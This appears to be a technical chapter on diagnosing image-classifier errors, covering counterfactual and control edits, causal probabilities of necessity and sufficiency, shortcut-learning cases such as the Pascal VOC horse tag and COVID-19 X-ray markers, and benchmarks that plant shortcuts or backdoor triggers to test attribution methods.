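1. Weaken each point of the misclassified image's map in turn and record how far the prediction score falls.
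2. Take the point with the largest fall. Replace it with a point from one of 20 correctly classified reference images, choosing one that is similar to the original point and raises the correct label's score.
3. Repeat until the network returns the correct label, or give up after 100 rounds.
4. Compare the maps from before and after. The result is one set of areas that supported the wrong label and another that supports the correct one.

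The stopping rule applies the correction test to internal values. In one example, a network labelled a cactus wren "Geococcyx", the roadrunner genus. The bird's head supported the wrong label before the swaps, and its feet supported the correct one afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues call the scores from step 1 approximate Shapley values, but each score reflects only one change to the complete map, not an average over many combinations. The scores can therefore miss features that substitute for each other. In the two-label husky example, weakening only the ears or only the muzzle would still produce "wolf", so both would score 0, although their Shapley values are 1/6.

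The method narrows the search from a whole bird to its head or feet, but it doesn't identify which property of that area matters. A patch of foot from a reference image may differ in colour, shape and texture at once. The evaluation measures how strongly the highlighted areas affect the scores and does not include planted causes, so we don't know how often those areas are the true causes.

### When an edit changes more than the property

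The most serious problem with all these methods is that their edits usually change more than one property. Researchers call such edits entangled. If an editor replaces the snow around the husky with bare ground, a realistic result is also darker, because snow reflects light. The editor may also remove the bluish tint from the dog's fur, redraw the texture of its coat and add paws that the snow had covered. If the label changes to "husky", any of these differences could be the reason.

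Generators produce entangled edits because they learn from photographs in which certain things occur together. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator asked for bicycles may add cars. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that a generator trained to make faces look older may also turn their hair grey. Training discourages this if grey hair is listed as a separate property. Otherwise, the change in hair colour will count as an effect of age. Training the generator and the classifier on the same photographs makes the problem worse, because the generator can learn the same accidental link that misled the classifier.

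One remedy is a control edit, in which the same editor alters the same image but leaves the suspected property unchanged. For the husky, the editor could redraw the snow as snow. If the classifier's label still changes, something other than removing the snow must have caused the change. Goyal and colleagues ran a similar check by giving their digit images a random label unrelated to their content. The random label had a measured effect of 0.003, compared with 0.152 for changing the digit itself. They note that failing such checks suggests an estimate is badly wrong, though passing them does not prove it right.

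A control edit, in which the generator runs with no property changed, would also expose a fault that Bjøru and colleagues describe in their own generator. The generator represents age only as young or old, so when it is set to keep a person young and change another property, it may make someone near the dividing line look younger. This is especially misleading when the classifier had wrongly labelled that person "old", because the slight change in age can correct the label and the correction will be attributed to the other property.

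The second remedy is to have people check the edits. Reviewers should see the original and edited photographs but not the classifier's labels, because reviewers who know the labels could, even unintentionally, reject edits that contradict the suspected cause. They should answer three questions: has the snow gone, is this still the same husky, and what else has changed? The correction test depends on the second question, because "husky" is no longer the correct label if the editor has turned the dog into another breed. The investigator should apply the same rules to the control edits and report how many images the reviewers rejected.

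Reviewers cannot replace control edits, however, because a classifier may react to changes that people don't see, as some of the Mirror-CFE images show.

### Stating how the properties affect one another

Some accompanying changes are correct, such as the brightening that real snow causes in a scene. A causal graph shows which changes an edit should allow. It has a node for each property and an arrow from each property to those it affects, such as from snow to brightness.

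The framework by Bjøru and colleagues combines a graph of this kind with an image generator and the classifier. When a user changes one property, the graph determines what happens to the properties that depend on it, the generator draws the result, and the classifier labels it. The output is a probability of sufficiency:

P(ŷ_do(z = z′) = ŷ′ | x, ŷ), where ŷ′ ≠ ŷ

The test uses the probability that image x, which received the label ŷ, would have received ŷ′ if property z had had the value z′. The classifier always gives the same label to the same image, but the result is a probability because changing z has uncertain effects on other properties. For example, growing older may or may not turn someone's hair grey.

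Bjøru and colleagues illustrate this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and a classifier that labels faces "young" or "old". For one woman labelled "young", they generated four older versions. The classifier still returned "young" for the version without grey hair or glasses, but returned "old" for the versions with grey hair, glasses or both. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the chance that ageing would have given her grey hair or glasses, which is 0.121 in their causal model. If the model's graph had no arrows from age to hair and glasses, the probability would be 0 for the same classifier and photograph, so a reader needs the graph to interpret either number.

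In the test photographs, adding grey hair to people the classifier had labelled "young" changed the label in 31.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for adding glasses. Grey hair changed the label for 58.0 percent of men and 18.1 percent of women. The generator may have caused some of these changes, since its images of grey hair were of poorer quality, as Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge.

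The definition requires only a different label, so someone investigating an error has to set ŷ′ to the correct one.

A graph can also be wrong. Bjøru and colleagues derived theirs partly from correlations in the data and used a language model to choose the arrows' directions. They admit that some arrows are debatable, such as the one from gender to smiling. Even a correct graph does not determine the probabilities, so they had to add assumptions about how each property responds to the others. In the resulting model, about 77 percent of people never go grey. These assumptions hardly matter for the woman's photograph, because every model consistent with the graph and the data gives a probability between 0.121 and 0.138. But they warn that, in general, two models that fit the same data can give opposite explanations, each with apparent certainty. An investigator should therefore report the range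 as well as the single figure.

### A worked test: many edits of one photograph

An image editor that uses randomness produces a different picture each time, so a single successful edit is weak evidence. In an invented example, a classifier mislabels a photograph of a husky in snow as "wolf". An investigator uses such an editor to replace the snow with bare ground 100 times, and the classifier labels 70 of the results "husky". As a control, the investigator uses the same editor to redraw the same area as snow 100 times, and the classifier labels 12 of the results "husky".

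Removing the snow therefore raises the rate of correct labels by 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. Without the control, the investigator would have reported 0.70 and given the snow credit for corrections that the editor can produce by itself. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error, which assumes that the edits are independent of one another, gives

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.11

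The interval is therefore about 0.47 to 0.69, and chance differences between edits are very unlikely to explain the result.

The count should include only edits that the classifier labels correctly. If it labeled 18 of the other 30 snow-free edits "malamute", a test that accepted any new label would report 88 successes instead of 70.

These controls do not deal with brightness, because redrawing the snow leaves the scene as bright as before. To separate snow from light, the investigator can add two more sets of 100 edits:

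| Edit | Edits labelled "husky" | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Snow redrawn as snow (control) | 12 | – |
| Snow replaced, light free to change | 70 | 0.58 ± 0.11 |
| Snow replaced, original brightness and fur colour restored | 52 | 0.40 ± 0.12 |
| Snow redrawn as snow, picture darkened to match the snow-free edits | 31 | 0.19 ± 0.11 |

In these results, the snow has a large effect even when the light stays the same, and darkening the picture also has a smaller effect. The two effects need not add up to 0.58, because darkening might matter more or less once the snow is removed. The investigator can attribute the error to snow with some confidence, but should add that part of the effect may come from the light it reflects. If the third row had been close to the control, it would have been better to conclude that snow mattered only because it brightened the scene.

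All these margins measure only the editor's randomness on one photograph. With 10,000 edits in each of the first two sets, the margin would shrink from 0.11 to about 0.01, but the investigator would still have studied only one dog in one place. Another husky in snow might get the label "wolf" because of its pose or a fence behind it. To find out how often snow is responsible, the investigator would have to repeat the test on many photographs and calculate the margin from how much the results vary between photographs.

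## Checking whether the same feature causes other errors

Editing one photograph can show that snow caused one error, but not that the classifier has a defect, meaning that it tends to repeat the mistake when the same feature appears. The error may have depended on a combination of details that rarely occurs. Someone deciding whether to retrain or withdraw the classifier needs to know how many other photographs it will misclassify in the same way.

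### Turning the attribution into a prediction

The investigator can turn "the snow caused this error" into a testable prediction that the classifier mislabels huskies on snow more often than huskies on grass. Testing it requires photographs of huskies on each background. The investigator should decide beforehand which labels count as errors and leave out the original photograph, because the prediction came from it.

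The two groups should differ as little as possible apart from the snow. One way is to photograph the same dogs in both settings, at the same distance and with the same camera. Another is to edit each photograph into a snow version and a grass version, with the control edits described earlier. Real photographs never match perfectly, and edited ones may contain traces of the editing, so agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either result alone. None of the photographs should come from the training set, since the classifier may have memorised their labels.

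### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an error that occurred with a feature present would not have occurred without it. Under two assumptions, it depends only on the two error rates:

PN = [P(error with feature) − P(error without feature)] / P(error with feature)

Suppose the classifier mislabels 40 of 100 huskies on snow and 8 of 100 on grass. Then PN = (0.40 − 0.08)/0.40 = 0.80. About 8 of the 40 errors on snow would have happened without the snow, and the other 32 would not. With samples this small, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for PN of about 0.59 to 0.90.

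The first assumption is that there is no confounding: apart from the effect of the snow, the two groups would have had the same error rate. This fails if, for instance, people tend to photograph dogs on snow from further away, and the classifier does worse on distant dogs. The same 40 and 8 errors might then break down as follows:

| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Distant dogs | 36 errors in 80 | 4 errors in 20 |
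| Close dogs | 4 errors in 20 | 4 errors in 80 |
| All dogs | 40 errors in 100 | 8 errors in 100 |

On grass, the classifier mislabels 20 percent of distant dogs and 5 percent of close ones. At those rates, the 80 distant and 20 close dogs in the snow group would have produced 16 + 1 = 17 errors on grass, not 8. PN falls to (40 − 17)/40, or about 0.58.

The second assumption is that the feature never prevents an error. Editing the same 100 snow photographs to show grass would test this. Suppose the edits correct 35 of the 40 errors but also make the classifier mislabel 3 of the 60 dogs it had labelled correctly. The error rate on grass is still 8 in 100, so the formula still gives 0.80, but the snow was necessary for 35 of the 40 errors, a proportion of 0.875. If there is no confounding, a failure of this assumption can only make the formula's answer too low, so an investigator who is unsure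 about the assumption can report 0.80 as a minimum, before allowing for sampling error.

### The disputed photograph

A PN of 0.80 is an average over all the errors on snow. The disputed photograph is either one of the 32 that the classifier would have labelled correctly on grass or one of the 8 that it would have mislabelled anyway, and we can't tell which from the average.

A classifier can be rerun on an edited photograph to test whether a feature caused a particular error. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, nobody can rerun the illness without the drug, so rates in groups of patients may be the best evidence available. If a clean edit replaces the snow in the disputed photograph and the label changes from "wolf" to "husky", the snow was a but-for cause of that error, even if it rarely causes others. If the label stays "wolf" in every good edit, the snow was not a but-for cause,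 even with a PN of 0.80.

When the direct test is possible, it should therefore decide the individual case. The population estimate becomes more important when the developer has deleted that version of the classifier, or when nobody can change the property without changing much else, as with a patient's age in a scan. The legal standard of proof determines how high the probability must be.

### The tag on the horse photographs

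A classifier can depend on an irrelevant feature and still score well. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on the 2007 version of Pascal VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 labels. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and the other was a neural network. They did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.5 and 81.6 percent. Average precision here measures how well a classifier ranks the horse photographs above the others.

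The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each classifier relied on. This method passes the output score backwards through the classifier and divides it among the pixels. The network's saliency map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. The researchers then looked through the collection and found similar tags on about 20 percent of the horse photographs, a problem nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

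The researchers edited two images to test whether the tag affected the label. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse. The network's output hardly changed, which suggests that the edit had not damaged the rest of the picture. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

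*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites this case to argue that a single test image can be enough to detect such a fault. One saliency map was enough to raise the suspicion, but the evidence for a pattern came from the number of horse photographs with the tag and from the average saliency map for all horse photographs, which also highlighted the bottom of the image and its left corner. The two edits show that the tag could decide a label, but they don't measure how often it did.

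On this collection, the tag mostly helped the classifier get the right answer, so someone who examined only its errors could easily have missed the defect. If the classifier relies on the tag, it should miss untagged horses and return "horse" for other tagged pictures. Testing the second prediction requires adding tags to pictures without horses, since in this collection the tags appeared mainly on pictures of horses.

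### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

The tag affected one label out of 20. The whole training set encouraged shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors studied in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). The researchers trained networks in the same way as several published detectors, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and other online sources and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the diagnosis.

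The networks performed well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on a second collection, from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the second collection. The drop also remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

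Saliency maps often highlighted laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body on an X-ray. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect.

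This is strong evidence that the markers influenced the networks, but attributing a particular false positive to a marker would still require running the correction test on that X-ray.

Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut if both hospitals share it. The networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, and positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in data from new sources. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That estimate is less certain than the marker result, because the COVID-19 detectors may not have used a patient's sex even though networks can recognise it.

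*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason a review found few clinically viable models a year into the pandemic. It adds that more data does not necessarily help. More X-rays from the same two sources would have contained the same link between source and diagnosis.

### Tracing the feature to the training data

To find out why snow misleads the classifier, an investigator can start by counting how often snow appears with each label in the training images. An imbalance is a reason to suspect that the classifier learned to use snow as a shortcut, but it doesn't prove it. Goyal and colleagues' network, for example, learned to ignore the colour of the bars despite a similar imbalance.

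Delzer and Bender (April 2026) show how much the effect of an imbalance can vary in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They tested nine small training sets drawn from five kinds of image. In four of the sets, a particular irrelevant feature appeared in 98 percent of the images with one label and 2 percent of those with the other. They trained a ResNet-18 on 800 images from each set, then checked it on 200 more with the same imbalance, and finally on new images in which they measured each combination of label and feature separately.

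| Task | Irrelevant feature | Accuracy with the same imbalance | Accuracy on the worst combination, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 7.3% |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 9.2% |
| Blond or not | Person's gender | 92.0% | 38.2% |

All four networks looked accurate on images with the same imbalance. The damage was smallest when the irrelevant feature was gender, which is harder to recognise than a colour or a watermark. Three of the networks had labelled every training image correctly, including the few exceptions to the pattern, so new images are needed to reveal the defect.

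Retraining on balanced data is a more direct test, but it can change a network in unrelated ways. The investigator should therefore train several networks on balanced data and several on the same number of images with the original imbalance, then run the disputed photograph through each. If only the networks trained on balanced data usually label the photograph correctly, the imbalance probably caused the error.

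Delzer and Bender compared five ways to repair a network that had learned a shortcut. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best on six of the nine datasets. It edits images until the network labels them differently, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. On the squares dataset, this raised average accuracy across the four combinations from 51.1 to 94.5 percent. On one of the two tissue datasets, the average stayed at 75.4 percent and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent.

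These results may overstate how well the method works. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which an investigator studying a real shortcut may not have, and Bender had helped develop the method. Repairs were also hard to confirm because the 200 images used for checking included only two of each rare combination. Accuracy on such a combination could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and the researchers sometimes chose a version of a network that did poorly on new images.

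### Tools that group errors

The methods so far need a suspected feature. If an investigator has hundreds of errors and no suspect, a grouping tool can look for something they share. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced with the horse example, groups images by their saliency maps:

1. It computes a saliency map for each image.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same size and shape.
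3. It groups similar maps and looks for clear gaps between the groups.
4. A person examines the groups and decides what the images in each have in common.

SpRAy found four groups of saliency maps for the horse photographs. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding event. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that did not use the tag. This network partly recognised aeroplanes by the strips, usually plain blue, that had been added at the borders to make each picture square. People had looked through the saliency maps and missed this. Changing how the strips were filled strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network was using them.

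SpRAy worked much less well in the 2026 study. Delzer and Bender used it to sort images by the irrelevant feature and compared the groups with the known answers. The groups were nearly perfect for background brightness but unusable for gender. In one of the watermark sets, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have contained 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand on a plot. They also had an advantage over an investigator who suspects no particular feature, because they knew which one they were looking for.

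Some groups reflected a different feature. Tissue images were grouped by whether a black bar covered part of the picture, and photographs of faces by background colour. These features might have been further shortcuts, or they might have had little effect on the label. Delzer and Bender did not test them, so the groups show only associations. An intervention could test this, for example by adding the black bar to other tissue images and checking whether their labels change.

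The investigator also needs to compare the errors with the correctly labelled images. If 30 of 40 misclassified huskies are on snow, but 75 percent of all the husky photographs show snow, then snow is no more common among the errors than elsewhere, and the count is not evidence that snow caused them. Testing many properties also produces false leads. At the usual 5 percent significance level, testing 168 properties unrelated to the errors would flag about eight by chance. The investigator should therefore test any flagged property on images that were not used to find it.

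### Trying to prove the explanation wrong

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a hypothesis that people should try to falsify. They studied a model that assigns a risk score to each small patch of bowel cancer tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that aggressive tumour features and invasion of fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it.

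To test this, the researchers moved a window slightly across a tissue slide to bring one feature into view, and recorded the score at three overlapping positions. Bringing healthy glands into view raised the score, contrary to the explanation. Immune cells also raised the score in one region, although patches with immune cells often scored low elsewhere. Fat cells mixed with tumour cells consistently raised the score, as predicted.

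Such a counterexample can refute a claim that a feature always lowers the score. It is weaker evidence about what raised the score, because moving the window also brings in other tissue and removes some at the opposite edge. Replacing only the glands or the immune cells would be a cleaner test.

Schirris and colleagues also measured how well different explanations predicted the model's scores. The AI model GPT-4o described each of 132 patches, then used the description and one explanation to predict a high or low score. The results below are on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

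| Explanation | All 132 patches | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test distinguished sensible explanations from absurd or reversed ones, but not the detailed explanation from a one-line version. An explanation that the moving-window results had partly contradicted also did fairly well. A feature can predict the score because it often occurs with the real cause, so a high result on this test does not replace an intervention.

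Schirris and colleagues' test also concerns the model's output, whether right or wrong. To study errors, an investigator would need to use the explanation to predict which patches get a wrong score, rather than which get a high one. That requires reliable labels for the patches, which the original test did not need.

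## Testing attribution methods where the true cause is known

Anyone who relies on an attribution method needs to know how often it finds the true cause of an error. Researchers can't measure this on real photographs, because there is usually no independent record of why a classifier mislabelled one. Most published comparisons therefore use scores that don't require knowing the cause. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers make a classifier depend on a feature they chose, so they know the right attribution in advance.

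### Size, insertion and deletion

The simplest score is the size of the pixel set needed to recover the original label. One starts with a fully masked image and uncovers pixels in the order a tool ranks them until the classifier gives that label again. A smaller set contains fewer irrelevant pixels.

An insertion curve starts from the same masked image but records the classifier's confidence in the label as more pixels appear. If the ranking is good, confidence rises early and the area under the curve is large. A deletion curve starts from the full image and masks pixels in the same order, so with a good ranking, confidence should fall early and the area should be small. Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the classifier's confidence in the full image. An insertion score can then exceed 1, because some pixels lower the confidence and a good ranking places them last.

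The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, and RISE averages the classifier's confidence over many randomly masked copies of the image. GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP estimate Shapley values in different ways.

| Tool | Size (share of image) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
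|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

ReX does best on size and insertion. The size comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers measured every tool with ReX's final step, which the other tools do not normally use. The ranking also depends on the classifier. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM's sets grew to 63 percent of the image, and LIME scored higher than ReX on insertion (0.73 to 0.69), although ReX's sets were still the smallest. The smallest set is also not always the most useful to a reader. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019), which introduced DeepCover, cites evidence that people prefer explanations with some redundancy.

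Chockler and colleagues reject deletion curves as a measure of quality. In their example, a photograph of a starfish has a good insertion score of 0.97 but an apparently poor deletion score of 0.32. ReX had found four separate areas that were each sufficient for "starfish", so the classifier's confidence stayed high until all four were deleted. A photograph of a bison with only one such area had a deletion score of 0.10. The starfish's higher deletion score therefore results from the photograph and the classifier, not from a fault in the explanation. They add that a tool can get a good deletion score on such an image only if its map gives little information about the other areas, so that later deletions are close to random and break them all up.

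Their table supports them in a way they do not mention. Masking or uncovering pixels in random order gives two curves with the same area on average. KernelSHAP's two scores are almost equal, so its ranking is probably not much better than random, yet its deletion score is better than those of ReX, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE. Masking scattered pixels damages the whole picture at once, which can remove a label faster than masking its causes one at a time. An investigator can test whether a region was a but-for cause by masking that region and checking the label, without using the area under the curve.

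### Why these scores say little about errors

Size, insertion and deletion all concern the label the classifier gave. None of them measures whether changing the highlighted pixels produces the correct label. In the three-label husky example, a tool with a perfect insertion score could rank the collar last, even though the collar is part of the correction.

Scoring a tool by how much of its explanation falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object assumes that the classifier used the object. If the classifier called a husky a wolf because of the snow, a tool that correctly highlighted the snow would score 0 percent, while one that always highlighted the animal would score 100 percent. On Pascal VOC photographs, with the same ResNet-50, 64 percent of the pixels in ReX's sets lay inside the outline, compared with 16 to 32 percent for the other tools. On ECSSD, a collection of more complex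 images, Grad-CAM and LIME scored slightly higher than ReX.

The DeepCover paper reports a case in which a network correctly labelled a photograph "cowboy hat", but the pixels DeepCover extracted were on the wearer's face. Compared with an outline of the hat, this result would count as a failure by DeepCover, when it may have exposed a flaw in the network. ReX's sets nearly always lie inside or overlap human outlines, which Kelly and colleagues treat as a sign that the sets are in reasonable places. That offers some reassurance when the label is correct, but when it is wrong, an unexpected position may be what the investigator is looking for.

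The "Photobombing" images, the photographs with added patches described earlier, come closer to having a known answer. The score is the share of an explanation that lies outside the patch. Since no patch changed the label, a tool could score well without being able to find the cause of an error.

Picking pixels at random also produces a high score on this test. KernelSHAP, whose ranking again looks close to random on these images, scored 92 percent, more than any other tool except ReX. This suggests that the patches cover about 8 percent of the picture, so about 92 percent of randomly picked pixels would lie outside them. ReX did better than chance, at 97 percent. LIME, at 89 percent, and Grad-CAM, at 85, included more of the patch than a random choice would, possibly because Chockler and colleagues, who created the images in 2021, placed the patches over parts of the object, where a tool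 that highlights a broad area is likely to include them.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that the classifier uses it

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes a protocol that Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. They add known shortcut words to the training data, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether attribution methods rank those words near the top. The second step is needed because a network may ignore a planted feature, as Goyal and colleagues' network ignored the colour of the bars. A method would then be right not to highlight that feature.

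*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) applies the same idea to images in a small demonstration. A white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner served as a shortcut for "automobile". The network trained with it was right on 98.0 percent of marked test images but only 63.0 percent of clean ones, whereas an ordinary network scored 83.5 and 86.5 percent. The gap confirms that the first network used the square. On marked images, the highest point of the heat map fell inside the square 96 percent of the time for a simple saliency map and 100 percent for Grad-CAM.

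On clean images, the peak still fell in the empty corner 92 percent of the time for Grad-CAM and 56 percent for the saliency map. The book interprets this as the network still relying on the square internally. That may be right, because a missing square can cause an error. If the network mislabels an automobile for that reason, adding the square would correct the label. But some errors on clean images must have other causes, and a map that points to the corner almost every time can't be used to distinguish them from errors caused by the missing square.

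*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports errors that were clearly caused by a missing feature. The network had learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to their training photographs, and it often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not show the cause on a misclassified sheep because the patch was not in the image. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction back to the training images. The result for the white square does not really contradict this, because the experimenters in that case knew which corner to check. A reader who saw a bright spot on an ordinary corner would have no reason to think that a white square was missing.

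A method that works with named properties can directly attribute an error to a missing feature. For example, Abid and colleagues' search attributed the misclassification of dogs to missing snow.

### Backdoors: wrong labels with a known cause

A backdoor most closely matches the investigator's problem. Someone trains a network to return a chosen wrong label when a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image, and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger causes the error, so removing it should restore the right answer.

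The DeepCover paper includes such a test on a face recognition network with a square trigger in the lower right corner. Researchers often measure how well a tool locates a region by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted pixels and the true region divided by the total area they cover together. When the highlighted pixels were the 8 percent that DeepCover ranked highest, the IoU was at least 0.5 for 80 percent of the triggers. This is good evidence that masking can find a strong, compact cause of error. However, the paper reports no figures for other tools on these images, or for how often DeepCover highlighted the corner when the trigger had not caused the label.

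The same researchers pasted part of a red panda onto randomly chosen photographs and kept 1,000 of the resulting images that two networks both labelled "red panda". The pasted region is the known source of the label, though it is debatable whether the label is an error, since the image does contain part of a red panda.

| Lowest IoU that counts as a success | DeepCover | RISE | Extremal | Grad-CAM |
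|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.7% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 54.9% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 9.8% | 25.7% | 2.2% | 0% |

The best tool depends on how strict the threshold is. RISE found the region less often than DeepCover but outlined it more precisely when it did. Grad-CAM could score zero even when its map covered the right spot, because a coarse map can include too much of the surrounding area.

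No published study appears to have tested ReX on errors with a planted cause. The 2026 evaluation uses ImageNet, Pascal VOC, ECSSD and the Photobombing images, none of which contains planted errors. The closest evidence comes from ReX's predecessors, in DeepCover's results and the 2021 program's slightly lower score on the red panda images. These results make it plausible that ReX would find a trigger that produces the wrong label by itself. They are weaker evidence about errors that need several features together, and they don't include a false-alarm rate.

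The most careful backdoor benchmark leaves out masking tools altogether. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, start with a clean image x and a copy x̃ that contains the trigger and gets the wrong label. An attribution method ranks the pixels of x̃. The researchers then replace the highest-ranked pixels with those of the clean image:

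x̂ = x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

Here S is 1 for each blamed pixel and 0 for the others, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The replacement pixels come from the original photograph, so no masking value has to be chosen, and the repaired image stays close to what the network has seen in training. Someone investigating a real error has no clean copy from which to take replacement pixels.

One of their measures is the share of repaired images that still get the planted wrong label. Another comes closer to the correction test. Let Δ_wrong be the fraction of the trigger's effect on the wrong label's score that remains after the repair, and Δ_true the fraction of the correct label's lost score that the repair restores. The measure is the average of

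(Δ_true)² + (1 − Δ_wrong)²

which is 2 for a complete repair. In an invented example, the trigger makes a network label a dog "truck". The numbers are the network's raw scores, before it converts them to confidences:

| Image | "truck" | "dog" | "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 8 | 3 | dog |
| With the trigger | 11 | 2 | 3 | truck |
| After replacing the blamed pixels | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | cat |

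The network no longer predicts the planted label, so the repair counts as a success on the first measure. But Δ_wrong is (2 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.1 and Δ_true is (2.5 − 2)/(8 − 2) ≈ 0.08, which gives a combined score of about 0.82 out of 2. Repairing the blamed pixels was enough to stop the network predicting "truck", but it still doesn't recognise the dog. Yang and colleagues designed the combined measure to catch methods that suppress the wrong label without restoring the right one.

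They applied the benchmark to nine methods that use a network's gradients or internal values. They excluded LIME, SHAP, occlusion and other masking methods, saying that these require a lot of computation and that earlier work found them unreliable. Their reasons may be sound for a comparison of fast methods, but the exclusion leaves methods built on causal definitions untested on the benchmark best suited to errors. Running ReX on the same images would fill this gap without any change to the design, since ReX also ranks pixels.

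### Whether a method blames features the classifier ignores

A test should check both that a method finds the planted cause and that it ignores irrelevant marks. A method that highlights every conspicuous object would find most planted causes, but it would also attribute errors to marks that had no effect.

An early check is whether explanations depend on the classifier at all. According to Yang and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by randomising networks' parameters and training labels and seeing whether the explanations changed. If an explanation map looks the same after everything the network learned has been erased, it cannot be showing what the network learned. DeepCover's developers report that its explanations do change as training proceeds. Passing this check doesn't show that a map is correct, though, because a map can change with the network and still highlight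 the wrong feature.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They then applied five attribution methods (deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation) to the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

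The networks from the first condition did use the watermark. When it was no longer associated with dogs, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A working attribution method should therefore give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in those from the second condition, whose training data did not link it to either animal.

Instead, in all three conditions, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of a watermark explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in the scores, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two conditions, whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained 2 to 3 percent. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't depend on any network, gave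 similar results.

The researchers also stored the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks performed as well as before, but for GradientSHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, this change in encoding made adding the watermark lower the area's importance instead of raising it.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues planted a property, lightness, instead of a region. They darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. The performance of networks trained on these images fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the label. Yet the importance that four of the five methods gave to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, and differed little between networks that had learned the shortcut and networks that had not.

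Some of the importance given to unused watermarks was real. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that contained them (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermarks disturbed their output. A feature can cause an error even if it carries no information about the label. Clark and colleagues did not compare each map with the effect of removing the watermark from that photograph, which would have shown whether the watermark influenced the output or was merely conspicuous. The comparison between the first two conditions is less ambiguous, and its result is hard to explain in another way.

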